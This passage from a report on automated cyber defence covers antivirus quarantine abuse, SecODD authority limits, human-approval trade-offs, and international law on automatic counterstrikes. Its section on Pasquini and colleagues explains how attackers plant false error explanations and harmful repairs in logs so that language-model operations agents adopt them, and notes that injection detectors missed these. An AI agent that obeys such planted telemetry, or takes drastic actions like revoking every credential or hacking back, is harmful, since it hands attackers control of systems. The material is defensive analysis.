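- The browser Chrome kept its cookies, which keep users logged in to websites, in one database. A cookie from a malicious website could make the antivirus program block the database, so that the user had to log in again and the attacker had a chance to interfere.

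The first attack can also disable a second automatic defence. Some programs read the login file to find and block people who are guessing passwords, and these programs stop working if the antivirus program has removed the file.

Checking emails and web traffic for the same fragments before they arrive is only a partial defence, because the filter would need the same signatures as the product on the laptop. About 95 per cent of the signatures set off one product but not the others, so one company's mail filter would usually let through a fragment that triggers another company's product on the laptop.

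Application developers can limit the damage by storing each sender's data in a separate file, so that a mistaken quarantine removes one email instead of thousands. Wressnegger and colleagues point out that Apple Mail already did this with messages and Microsoft Edge with cookies. Encrypting stored data also works, though other programs can no longer read it easily. Antivirus companies can apply each signature only to the type of file in which the malware occurs. Lists of files that the software must never quarantine help less, because a list of Windows files does not protect a customer's inbox.

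A possible real-world case dates from 2014. The Bitcoin blockchain, the shared record of all Bitcoin payments, contained the signature of an old virus called Stoned. Microsoft Security Essentials, a free antivirus program, mistook the blockchain file for the virus and removed it. Thousands of people keep identical copies of the blockchain, so one harmless fragment could affect all of them who used that program. Wressnegger and colleagues could not establish who was responsible or whether it was an attack, a demonstration or something else.

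Since the experiments nine years ago, antivirus products have come to rely more on how programs behave. This makes a fragment in a stored file less useful to an attacker, but it does not stop an attacker who can imitate the behaviour or write false records of it.

### False telemetry for language-model agents

Language models give attackers a new opportunity because the content of a log can influence a model's decisions, not just trigger a response. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested AIOps (AI for IT operations) agents, which diagnose faults in computer systems and repair them or recommend a repair. These agents do not look for intruders, but like response agents they read telemetry and act on it.

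The attacker in these experiments had no password, knew nothing about the agent, and could only use the application's public website. That was enough, because applications record errors in detail to help staff find the cause, and these records often include what the user typed. For example, if someone searches for a user who doesn't exist, the log may contain the name exactly as entered.

The attack had three stages. First, a program sent the website requests that were bound to fail. These contained a false explanation of the errors and a harmful repair, which the application copied into its logs. Second, when there were more than 100 errors in a minute, an alert started the agent. Third, the agent searched the logs for the cause, found the attacker's explanation and adopted the repair. The attacker had caused all the errors, so the applications had no fault to repair.

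The researchers tried three harmful repairs. One was an instruction for the agent to add a software source that the attacker controlled, which would let the attacker install any program. Another replaced part of the system with an older version that had a known flaw. The third weakened a security setting, for example by switching internal checks from an encrypted connection to an unencrypted one.

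They combined these repairs with three test applications, two agent designs and two OpenAI models, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The attack succeeded in 90 per cent of the 180 trials.

| What varied | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Social network | 97% |
| | Online shop | 92% |
| | Hotel booking | 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and using tools | 91% |
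| | Flash, which also supervises its own work and learns from failures | 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Harmful repair | Install an old version with a known flaw | 93% |
| | Add the attacker's software source | 88% |
| | Weaken a security setting | 88% |

The hotel application was the hardest to attack because its records contained only the web addresses of requests, and the encoding of those addresses garbled the attacker's text. The attack also worked when the agent inspected the system on a schedule instead of in response to an alert. In that test, the combination of Flash and GPT-4.1, which was harder to fool, adopted the harmful repair in 11 of 15 trials.

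A trial counted as a success if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. Another language model judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no errors when they checked 20 cases by hand. The figures therefore measure how often agents reached the wrong conclusion, not how often an attacker went on to take over a system.

Human approval may not help much. The agents often added true details that the attacker had not supplied to the false explanation, such as the exact version of the web server. An engineer who checked those details would find them correct and might trust the rest. Pasquini and colleagues did not test this on people.

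Ordinary prompt injection, in which planted text tells a model to ignore its instructions, failed every time. The researchers tried ten well-known versions three times each in the setting that was easiest to attack. The agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half the cases and ignored it in most of the others. A false explanation in the log works better because it does not conflict with the agent's task of finding a cause and a repair, and it appears to supply both.

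Programs that detect prompt injection missed the false explanations for the same reason. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard2 detected none of them, and a research system called DataSentinel detected 15 per cent. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean telemetry.

Both models are now old, and GPT-4.1 resisted better than GPT-4o, so the newest models may be much harder to fool. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If a model resisted four attempts in five, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

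### Removing the attacker's words from the log

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes everything outsiders wrote instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Before the agent starts work, the defender sends a harmless marker through every input of the application and searches the telemetry for it to find which parts of each record an outsider can control. AIOpsShield then builds a template for each type of record. When the agent asks for logs, the software replaces the outsider's text with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused 50 errors.

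The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. They also had an agent attempt 12 diagnosis and repair tasks with real faults, three times each. It completed 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. The difference could easily be chance, but 36 runs are too few to rule out a small loss in performance.

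The result depends on defenders finding every input beforehand. Being able to read their own source code gives them an advantage, but any input they miss stays unprotected. Some records may also lack a regular structure that a template can match. A language model writes many of the templates, so Pasquini and colleagues recommend that a person check them. AIOpsShield also can't stop an attacker who tampers with the agent's tools or feeds the agent false information by another route.

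Removing users' text would be a harder choice for a security operations centre. It does little harm when the cause of a fault is a wrong port number, but an analyst investigating an intrusion often needs the exact command or web address that the attacker used. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work against security agents too, but they tested neither the attack nor the defence on them.

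AIOpsShield also doesn't stop an attacker from causing thousands of real errors or failed logins, and an agent may overreact to these even if it never reads anything the attacker wrote. A fixed list of permitted actions, like the one in PocketAgents, would limit the damage whether or not the agent reads the attacker's text. An agent that could restart a service but not add software sources or install old versions could not have carried out two of the three harmful repairs.

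### Attacks on learned defenders

False signals can steer agents trained by reinforcement learning, even though these agents do not normally read explanations. Pasquini and colleagues describe two earlier studies. In 2021, Molina-Markham and colleagues showed that an attacker could influence a trained network defender by tampering with its telemetry. In 2025, Burbano and colleagues studied an attacker who changed or invented logs and alerts to control a trained defender's actions.

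Both studies assumed that the attacker already controlled part of the network, a much greater advantage than being able to use a public website. But response agents normally face this situation, because they start work after an intruder has got in. They therefore get their least trustworthy telemetry from the machine they most need to assess.

Independent signals are the natural response, but they must also be hard for one intruder to falsify together. An intruder who controls the records behind two tests can make both give the same wrong answer, even if the tests seldom make the same mistake by chance. A laptop's own log and its antivirus program may therefore count as only one signal. A network switch's record of the laptop's traffic is a better second signal, because the intruder would have to take over the switch as well.

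False alarms alone could do great harm, since ordinary office activity made the automatic defenders in the Vejde experiments overreact. An attacker who set off the same alarms on purpose could probably make such a defender shut down much of the network, though Nyberg and colleagues did not test this. If isolation expired after a set time, the attacker would have to keep producing alarms, which would give staff more chances to notice the deception.

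An attacker can also defeat a learned defender by finding out what it overlooks, without forging anything. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) describes a method that gives simulated attackers actions an existing defender has not encountered, trains them against that defender, and then retrains the defender against them. In the tests, retraining significantly reduced the attackers' success, and the defender remained effective against the original attackers.

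Retraining is useful because real attackers change their methods, but the tests took place in simulated networks. A real attacker could also repeat the first step against the retrained defender, but would need a copy of it or many chances to observe it. A company that trains a defender for its own network can keep it private, but criminals can buy a commercial product and practise against it.

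## Deciding which actions need no approval

A fixed list of permitted actions, like the one in PocketAgents, limits the damage from honest mistakes as well as from deception, but someone still has to decide what goes on the list. The oldest worked-out method selects actions by how much harm a mistake would do, regardless of how certain the threat is.

### Acting when a mistake costs little

Security teams share feeds of indicators of compromise, which are internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints seen in attacks. *Deploying Indicators of Compromise (IOCs) for Network Defense* (Watson, 2021) reports that many teams subscribe to these feeds but do not routinely use them, partly because they are too large. Confirming that an indicator is malicious also takes time. *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Cyber Threat Intelligence Triage* (Frick, 2021) points out that attackers have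 often abandoned an address by the time anyone proves they used it.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), an American research centre, therefore proposed automating "low-regret" actions. An action is low-regret if it is extremely unlikely to disrupt the organisation even when the suspicion behind it is wrong. In the break-even rule, C is then so small that a modest p is enough. Johns Hopkins APL's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) sorts actions as follows:

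| | A mistake would cost little | A mistake could disrupt the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed threat | Automate, as products already do: remove malware, lock an account after repeated failed logins | Keep human oversight: install a patch, deal with an essential website that attackers have taken over |
| Unconfirmed threat | The best place to add automation: block a suspicious address that nobody in the organisation has ever contacted | Do not automate; investigate |

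The examples in the top left cell are doubtful. APL counts removing malware as low-regret partly because users have let antivirus programs do it for nearly two decades, but McAfee's antivirus program quarantined part of Windows as malware. Locking accounts lets a stranger shut out their owners. Blocking an address that nobody has contacted is easier to justify, because the defender can confirm in the logs that nobody has.

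*Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Response to Indicators* (Frick, 2021) describes the check step by step. Software discards known false positives and anything that existing tools already block. If an indicator matches an allow list of resources the organisation needs, an analyst reviews it. For the rest, the software searches the organisation's records and blocks the address if no person or program has ever contacted it. In APL's pilots, up to 99 per cent of the indicators that were not false positives passed this test.

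That figure is the share that software could block, not the share it blocked correctly. A clean record shows that a block would have done no harm so far, but a supplier that the company hires next week also has a clean record, and blocking it could do harm. Frick recommends making every block easy for staff to undo. The kind of indicator also matters. The IETF's *Indicators of Compromise* (2023) explains that a file fingerprint identifies one exact file, but an attacker can change it by recompiling the program. Addresses and domains are harder for attackers to replace, but blocking them produces varying rates of false positives.

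### What the pilots measured

In 2018 APL tried automation with three financial institutions and FS-ISAC, the finance industry's organisation for sharing information about threats. Software at FS-ISAC extracted indicators from members' emails, scored them and published them. Software at each institution then gathered background on every indicator and prepared a response, but an analyst had to approve it. Frick (2018), in *IACD & FS ISAC Financial Pilot Results*, gives typical times for one indicator:

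| Step | By hand | Automated, with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the indicator | 5 h 49 min | 1 min |
| Start the response | 4 h | 3 min |
| Finish the response and close the ticket | 10 min | 3 h 3 min |
| Total | 9 h 59 min | 3 h 7 min |

The automated process spent about three hours waiting for an analyst. Everything else took about seven minutes.

APL then ran a one-year pilot, funded by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with Arizona, Louisiana, Massachusetts, Texas and Maricopa County, Arizona. WorkScoop's *Automated cyberthreat intelligence pilot reduced states' response times to minutes* reports that blocking an indicator by hand could take three days. Automated blocking took about eight hours when a person approved it and about three minutes when no approval was needed.

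Neither set of published results includes the number of wrong blocks, although Johns Hopkins APL's *New Cyber Defense Feed Protects Government Systems in Live Trial* claims "near certainty" that the automatic blocks do not disrupt operations. A serious outage on these live government networks would probably have become known, but a clerk who could not open one website might never have reported it. Frick also states, without giving figures, that reviewing automatic blocks afterwards used analysts' time more efficiently than approving each one beforehand.

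### SecODD: where, when and how far an agent may act

The low-regret method suits outside addresses, but isolating a company's own server can be harmless on Sunday and ruinous on Monday. SecODD, the framework by Kang, Yun and Choi, deals with this by borrowing an idea from the regulation of self-driving cars. A car's "operational design domain" is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as certain roads in certain weather. Kang and colleagues define the equivalent for a defence agent as

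ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P,

where A stands for the types of machine and account, T for periods of time, D for levels of data sensitivity and P for the permitted actions. The organisation authorises combinations of the four, not actions alone.

In one example set of rules, an agent may isolate machines outside the live service without approval, but needs two people's approval to isolate anything customers use. During maintenance or a migration, it may only propose actions. It is never allowed to revoke every credential in the organisation. The rules can also include exceptions, such as temporarily allowing the agent to isolate a live server if there are strong signs of ransomware and recent proof that the relevant systems are trustworthy.

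At any moment the agent is in one of four control states:

- **Advisory:** it proposes an action and a person decides.
- **Reversible automated:** it acts alone, but only where staff can undo the action within a set time.
- **High-impact automated:** it takes a drastic action that the organisation authorised in advance, and people must review it afterwards.
- **Halt:** it stops and keeps only minimal powers.

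SecODD also quantifies human oversight as P_int, the probability that a qualified person could override the agent within a time limit. The organisation estimates P_int for each control state and time, using records of how quickly staff acknowledged alerts, whether the override worked and who was on call.

This number can be used in the break-even rule. Suppose staff overrode a test action within ten minutes in 18 of 20 drills, so P_int is 90 per cent. Isolating the hospital server needlessly cost $600,000 in the earlier example. If reversing the isolation within ten minutes cuts this to $60,000, the expected cost is 0.9 × 60,000 + 0.1 × 600,000, or $114,000, and the threshold for isolating the server falls from 23 to 5 per cent. If P_int is only 50 per cent at night, the threshold is 14 per cent, so the same agent could reasonably have more freedom by day than by night.

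However, drills only test whether staff can override an action they know about. When Microsoft Defender locked an employee's account in 2025, the analysts did not realise Defender had done it.

Staff must rehearse undoing every reversible action and time the recovery. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses the authority to act alone until a later rehearsal succeeds. Rehearsing on one machine would not reveal the overload that occurs when thousands reconnect at once, as AT&T customers' devices did. Operators must also be able to halt the agent through at least two independent channels.

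### SecODD's two scenarios

Kang and colleagues apply these tests to the two invented cases described at the start of this report. In the first, an agent mistakes an approved migration for ransomware and isolates a server. The audit finds that the logs were complete, a person could have intervened in time and the rollback worked. The agent fails only because nobody had entered the migration in its envelope. Kang and colleagues propose returning the agent to the advisory state whenever information about planned changes is missing or out of date.

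That remedy works if the whole calendar of changes stops updating. If the calendar is current but omits one migration, the agent cannot distinguish an unrecorded migration from no migration. The exception for strong signs of ransomware could make matters worse, since mass renaming is such a sign. Kang and colleagues also classify the agent's response as reversible, although it included freezing a service account, which they elsewhere call a high-impact action.

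In the second case, clocks drift after maintenance, logins fail, and the agent revokes every credential. This is a failure both because the conditions lay outside the agent's envelope and because staff heard about the revocation only afterwards. Kang and colleagues would remove this power from the agent by default and require approval from both a security supervisor and the owner of the login system. A warning about the clocks would also force the agent into the advisory or halt state. The clock warning is a more convincing remedy than the one for the migration, because software can detect clock drift without anyone recording it.

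To structure the question of responsibility afterwards, the framework scores the organisation that deployed the agent as

α × [outside the envelope] + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × [safeguards breached],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. Policymakers would choose the weights α, β and γ. The score guides an investigation and does not calculate damages.

Kang and colleagues evaluated the agent only by assuming the facts of both cases and working out which tests it would pass. They did not measure P_int, recovery times or error rates in a working security centre, and they note that the thresholds need to be calibrated in one.

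### When human approval protects nothing

SecODD and APL both leave the costliest actions to people, which helps only if people reject the wrong ones. Let r be the share of wrong actions that a reviewer rejects and m the share of right actions that the reviewer rejects by mistake. As before, H is the harm that immediate action prevents and L the harm that an attack does during the wait. Asking for approval is better than acting at once when

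(1 − p)rC > p[L + m(H − L)].

The left side is the damage the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the damage caused by delay and mistaken refusals. A reviewer who approves everything out of habit has an r of zero, so requiring approval only adds delay.

For the hospital server and ransomware as slow as Conti, waiting five minutes for a perfect reviewer was worthwhile unless the alarm was more than 78 per cent likely to be real. The employees whom Moosmann and colleagues tested were 83 per cent accurate. If the reviewer judges both real and false alarms with that accuracy, the limit falls to about 51 per cent. Those employees had a manageable number of cases, and a tired analyst may do worse.

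Alarm fatigue lowers r because an analyst who must approve hundreds of routine blocks may stop reading them, and it raises m because an analyst who has seen many false alarms may dismiss a real attack. The earlier experiment, in which people trained on fewer attacks later missed more of them, supports the effect on m, but it does not show how often working analysts approve actions by habit. The APL pilots could have provided evidence of that, but their published results do not include how many blocks the analysts rejected. If they rejected almost none, the eight-hour wait in the state pilot had little benefit.

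The time that a person needs to judge an alert is usually much shorter than the time the alert waits. In the simplest model of a queue, with one analyst and alerts arriving at random, the average wait is

handling time × u/(1 − u),

where u is the share of the time that the analyst is busy. In the financial pilot, closing a ticket by hand took ten minutes. At that speed, a three-hour wait means that the analyst is busy about 95 per cent of the time. If software handled half the alerts without approval, the average wait for the others would fall to about nine minutes. Real analysts also have other duties and go home at night, so the model is crude, but it shows why removing trivial approvals can make the important ones much faster.

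Kang and colleagues add that a dashboard provides oversight only if a qualified person can understand the proposed action and stop it in time. The action is difficult to understand when the evidence comes from the agent itself, especially if an attacker has misled the agent, as in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments.

### The dispute over speed

Some practitioners consider even a fast approval too slow. In *AI expert warns 'machine-speed' cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the security specialist Yagub Rahimov warns that human-led defences may be unable to keep up with attacks coordinated by groups of AI agents. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) contrasts companies that need a board's approval for each change with an attacker whose software tries known flaws on tens of thousands of targets during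 a lunch break. Others, including the Dataminr speaker in *Cybersecurity Teams Which Don't Leverage AI are "Doomed to Fail"* (Palmer, 2026), want AI to assist people without replacing them.

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that attacks have been automatic since the Morris worm of 1988, which infected about a tenth of the internet within a day. He says that language models are among the slowest forms of automation, and that WannaCry could infect hundreds of machines in the time a chatbot takes to answer a greeting. He concludes that the defences that stop fast attacks are old and need no AI.

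CrowdStrike's measurements support part of each position. Criminals took about 90 minutes on average to reach a second machine in 2021, according to CrowdStrike's *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term "Zero Trust Security"* (2021), and 29 minutes in 2025. But the company had already reported a sharp fall over the two years before 2021, so the trend began before language models were much use to attackers. Russian state groups took under 19 minutes in an older CrowdStrike analysis, summarised in Duo's *Attackers move quickly defenders need to keep up*. These averages come from a vendor and cover changing sets of attackers, so small differences mean little.

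In APL's pilots, organisations' approval processes took three to eight hours, which would have been too slow to stop even the average criminal in 2021. Analysts would presumably respond faster to an intruder than to a routine indicator. Still, the pilots suggest that the wait for approval became too long to stop attackers well before human judgement itself became too slow.

Hutchins's claim that most attackers were not adopting generative AI has held up poorly, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks less than three months later. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a reply to Hutchins, also cites session logs, published in June, of an amateur who used commercial AI models to break into at least 14 companies. The reply points out that Hutchins relies on private experience that nobody else can check, just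 as vendors rely on private data.

The argument for prevention has held up better, and the National Cyber Security Centre's findings support it. A patched machine resists an exploit however quickly it arrives. In *Should you care about an "AI slowdown?"*, written for Cisco's threat researchers, Bianco (2026) also considers the basics the best investment. Dmitri Alperovitch devised CrowdStrike's target of detecting an intrusion in one minute, investigating it in ten and removing it in 60. According to Automox's *The Math of Modern Attacks* (2026), even he now thinks the target is too slow and wants defenders to return to prevention.

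Prevention still leaves open the question of which actions need human approval. The measures that flyingpenguin and Hutchins agree on include dividing the network into segments, changing passwords regularly and automatic quarantine, which is itself a defence that acts without approval. Hutchins objects to AI, not to automatic action. Patching raises the same question. Automox reports that attackers can now build a working exploit within an hour of a patch's release, and its security chief, Jason Kikta, wants companies to install patches by default, in stages, and look for reasons to hold back. That would remove human approval from a step where mistakes can be serious.

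Network segmentation helps preserve human approval. An intruder who can reach only ten machines does less harm during a five-minute wait than one who can reach ten thousand, so it is more often worth waiting for a reviewer.

Speed also doesn't help if the software makes bad decisions. American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* describes a presentation by two practitioners, Gupta and Mittal. Their teams worked faster when a model summarised and linked evidence, but when teams used an agent to make decisions or act on alerts, it created new incidents.

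### The May 2026 guidance

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released joint advice on agents built on language models. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), they recommend using such agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, this would exclude an agent that can isolate a hospital server.

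Several of the detailed recommendations bear on automatic response:

- The designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, never the agent.
- An agent may not take a high-impact action without prior approval. The examples include resetting a system and deleting critical records.
- Organisations classify each action by its likely impact, its probability and how easily staff can reverse it.
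- A person reviews any request to delete logs before the agent carries it out.
- Agents gain independence in steps, and lose it again after failures.

Preventing the agent from deciding which actions need approval is a sound precaution, because an attacker who can mislead an agent about a threat can probably also persuade it that no approval is needed. The agencies' suggestion that several agents jointly approve moderately important actions is weaker, because agents that share a model and read the same falsified log will tend to make the same mistake.

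The agencies focus on language models, but a fixed rule or an older statistical model can cut off the same server with the same consequences. They also set no numerical threshold for "high-impact", so each organisation must set its own. In July the Australian Signals Directorate applied the advice to cyber defence. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* lists much the same controls, including human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions.

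The hardest recommendation to apply is that an uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person. Stopping is safe for an agent that pays invoices, but during a possible ransomware attack it lets any encryption continue, and uncertainty is normal in the first minutes. An operator could reduce this problem by authorising a mild holding action in advance. For example, the agent might save a snapshot of the data and slow the suspicious account down while it waits for a person to decide whether to disconnect the server.

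## Automatic cyber defence between states, 2014–2026

When an automatic defence isolates the wrong server, the server's owner and customers usually suffer the consequences. Some states also want to act on computers abroad, where the same mistake could look like an attack by one government on another.

In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, a study for NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, Stroppa distinguishes passive from active defence. Passive defences, such as firewalls and antivirus programs, work only inside the system they protect. Active defences work outside it, for example by breaking into the machine that an attack seems to come from (hacking back). By this definition, quarantine and flood filters are passive, while Welchia, the 2003 worm that broke into strangers' computers to patch them, was active.

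Passive defences can still do harm abroad. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which software detects malicious commands aimed at an electricity substation. Within milliseconds, it isolates part of the operator's own network, reroutes control traffic and blocks outside addresses. All of this happens inside the operator's own country, but a neighbouring country's grid may depend on the same connections, and the neighbour's operators may mistake the disruption for a hostile act. Unlike a hack-back, however, these measures would leave no foreign intruder for them to find in their systems.

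### How a counterstrike could escalate

Suppose that country A runs a system that hacks back without human approval. A crisis could then develop in five steps:

1. Attackers in country C take over a hospital's server in country B and use it to attack a power company in country A.
2. A's system traces the attack to the hospital's server, the last machine in the chain and the only one it can observe.
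3. The system breaks into the server and disables it. The hospital loses its records, and other customers of the same hosting company may lose their services.
4. B's government finds that A has broken into a hospital. It may know nothing about the attack on the power company.
5. If B also has an automatic system, it strikes back at the machine that the intrusion came from, and A's system treats this as a second attack.

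The attackers in C may have wanted this outcome, which would make it a false-flag attack. They would not need to forge an address. The check for forged addresses would not help A, because the hospital's server really did send the traffic.

Damage to bystanders is hard to avoid even when people have time to plan. *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously* (Zetter, 2014) cites a Microsoft operation that shut down two botnets but also disabled thousands of unrelated internet domains.

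The break-even rule shows how much more certain a system must be before it acts abroad. Suppose that stopping an attack saves $10 million and that a wrong block at home costs $10,000. Blocking is then worthwhile if more than 0.1 per cent of alarms are real. If a wrong counterstrike has a 1 per cent chance of starting a crisis that costs $10 billion, its expected cost is $100 million, and striking back is worthwhile only if more than 91 per cent of alarms are real.

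The system must also identify the right machine. If 99 per cent of its alarms are real, but only 80 per cent of the machines it traces belong to the attacker, it hits the right target 79 per cent of the time, which is not enough. The true threshold is higher still, because even a correct counterstrike can start a crisis.

In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre calls a runaway exchange like the one in step 5 a "flash war". The name refers to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by about 9 per cent and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because trading programs reacted to one another.

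Two automatic defence systems can escalate a conflict even if neither is aggressive. Suppose each side programs its system to do as much harm as it has suffered, but each system overestimates its own side's losses by 10 per cent. Each reply is then 1.1 times as harmful as the last. If a reply takes ten seconds, the systems exchange 30 replies in five minutes, and the thirtieth does about 17 times (1.1³⁰) as much harm as the first attack. If people took a day over each reply, the same exchange would last a month, and somebody would probably call the other side. Real systems would eventually run out of machines they could break into, so the harm would stop growing, but at a level nobody had chosen.

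Defences that learn may add another risk. In *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (2021), Wyatt Hoffman of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that states may have to study or tamper with a rival's learned defence long before they want to defeat it. The rival cannot easily tell such an intrusion from preparation for an imminent attack.

### MonsterMind

The best-known claim about automatic retaliation concerns the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service. In August 2014 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor who had leaked many of its documents, told Wired magazine about a program called MonsterMind. According to Zetter's account of his claim, the system would use algorithms to search huge stores of traffic records for signs of a foreign attack and block it instantly without human involvement.

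Accounts differ on whether the program would also retaliate. Zetter wrote that it "could one day" return fire. James Bamford, who interviewed Snowden for Wired, wrote that MonsterMind "would automatically fire back, with no human involvement", in a passage that a reader quoted under Schneier's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014). Snowden did not specify what the counterstrike would be. It might have disabled the attacking computer or only removed the attacker's tools from it, a difference that would matter greatly to the owner of a hijacked machine.

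Snowden warned that the NSA's MonsterMind program could retaliate against the wrong target. In The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR* (2014), he imagines somebody in China making an attack appear to come from Russia, "And then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital." He also objected that the NSA would have to intercept everyone's traffic to learn what normal traffic looks like. The cryptographer Matt Blaze told Wired that anyone building such a system would know that attackers work through innocent people's machines, but that knowing this did not make hacking back less problematic.

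Nobody has publicly confirmed that the NSA finished MonsterMind, or that the system could retaliate or ever did. Snowden said the agency was still developing it when he left in 2013, and the agency would not answer Zetter's questions. Zetter noticed similarities to two known programmes, the Einstein sensors on US government networks and a $110 million military research project called Plan X, but could not establish whether MonsterMind existed. Other reports, such as the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report details NSA plans for cyberwarfare tool* (2014), relied on the same interviews, so they do not corroborate Snowden's account.

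There is no public record of states automatically exchanging cyberattacks. States keep most of their cyber operations secret, so an exchange may have happened, though a long or damaging one would have been hard to hide. The closest public example is the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, but its seven machines attacked one another on isolated computers, in fixed rounds and under a referee.

States are nevertheless interested in the technology. Stroppa lists Australia, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among those developing automatic cyber defence. A NATO research group created in 2016 has designed agents that would hide in the alliance's own networks and destroy enemy malware there. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that the US cyber strategy of March 2026 promotes using AI agents both to defend networks and to disrupt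 attackers.

### Why cyber operations have seldom escalated

Cyber operations that people control have rarely escalated. According to Stroppa, no state or international organisation has ever classified one as an armed attack. The United States answered Russian hacking during the 2016 election by expelling diplomats and imposing sanctions. Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran after a 2022 attack on Albanian government computers. Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) reports that when the Conti ransomware group attacked Costa Rica in 2022, the president declared a national emergency and asked Microsoft and three foreign governments for technical help.

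Broader research is consistent with these cases. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness catalogued known operations between rival states and found that few provoked a serious response. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. One exception was in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

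Only part of this evidence applies to automatic systems. States have mostly chosen operations that do limited damage, partly because these are less likely to provoke a full-scale response. An automatic system facing a small attack also has less to respond to.

The mild responses, however, came from people who had time to think. Albania was attacked in July 2022 and broke off relations in September. The United States and the European Union publicly blamed Russia in May 2022 for a February attack on the satellite company Viasat. In those weeks, officials could gather evidence, consult allies or decide to do nothing. A program that responds in ten seconds leaves no time for this. None of the known cases involved an automatic counterstrike, so they provide no direct evidence about how one would end.

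### The conditions for a countermeasure

International law permits self-defence only against an armed attack, and states disagree about what that means for cyber operations. Several require death, injury or physical destruction. France, Norway and Singapore would sometimes include severe effects on essential infrastructure, and the United States recognises a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force. If two automatic systems follow their own governments' definitions, one could therefore classify an operation as an attack while the other does not.

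A state that suffers an illegal act short of an armed attack may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by a group of experts at the invitation of NATO's cyber centre, applies them to cyber operations. Neither text is a treaty. More than a dozen states accept that the law of countermeasures covers cyber operations, while China has been more cautious. The table follows Stroppa's analysis.

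| Condition | What the state must do | Why it is hard for software |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Show that another state broke the law, or directed or controlled those who did | Software can identify a computer but not who gave the orders |
| Purpose | Aim only to end the illegal act or obtain reparation, and stop once that happens | Software must recognise that the other state has complied |
| Notice | Call on the other state to stop, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate | A reply takes much longer than the attack |
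| Proportionality | Keep the harm in proportion to the injury and the gravity of the illegal act | Gravity is a matter of judgement, and effects spread through shared networks |
| Reversibility | Choose, as far as possible, measures whose effects it can undo | Deleted data may be gone for good |
| Limits | Use no force and respect human rights and humanitarian law | Software must foresee the effects on people |

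Attribution in the legal sense takes more than tracing an address. A government may need intercepted messages or informants' reports to establish that a criminal group was following another state's instructions, and much of that evidence never passes through the defended network. A state also takes countermeasures at its own risk, so if its software strikes the wrong country, the strike is illegal even if the mistake was honest.

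Proportionality requires only that the response not be excessive; the two injuries need not match exactly. But the flash war example shows that two systems can quickly exceed any reasonable limit even when each makes only a small error in measuring the harm.

Most of the Tallinn experts thought that a state may choose any countermeasure that it can reverse, while a few would require the one least likely to worsen the dispute. It would be difficult for a state to guarantee in advance that it will meet either standard, because it usually knows too little about a foreign server to rehearse on an accurate copy, as a company can rehearse a rollback on its own servers.

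### Urgent cases

Notice is the hardest condition to reconcile with automatic action. Article 52 of the Commission's articles allows urgent countermeasures without an announcement or an offer of negotiations, and Canada, Israel, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States have addressed urgency in their published positions. Stroppa argues that even in an urgent case the victim must first demand that the other state stop. The legal scholar Carlo Focarelli doubts that customary law requires this. If Stroppa is right, a program could send the demand itself, but it would have to identify which government to address, and the demand would mean little if the program struck ten seconds later.

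A state also cannot avoid the notice requirement by declaring all its countermeasures urgent in advance, because under the Commission's commentary urgency is judged case by case. Stroppa, drawing on Michael Schmitt's chapter in Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), adds that a state must be able to justify acting without notice. If software made that choice, someone would have to reconstruct why from the logs.

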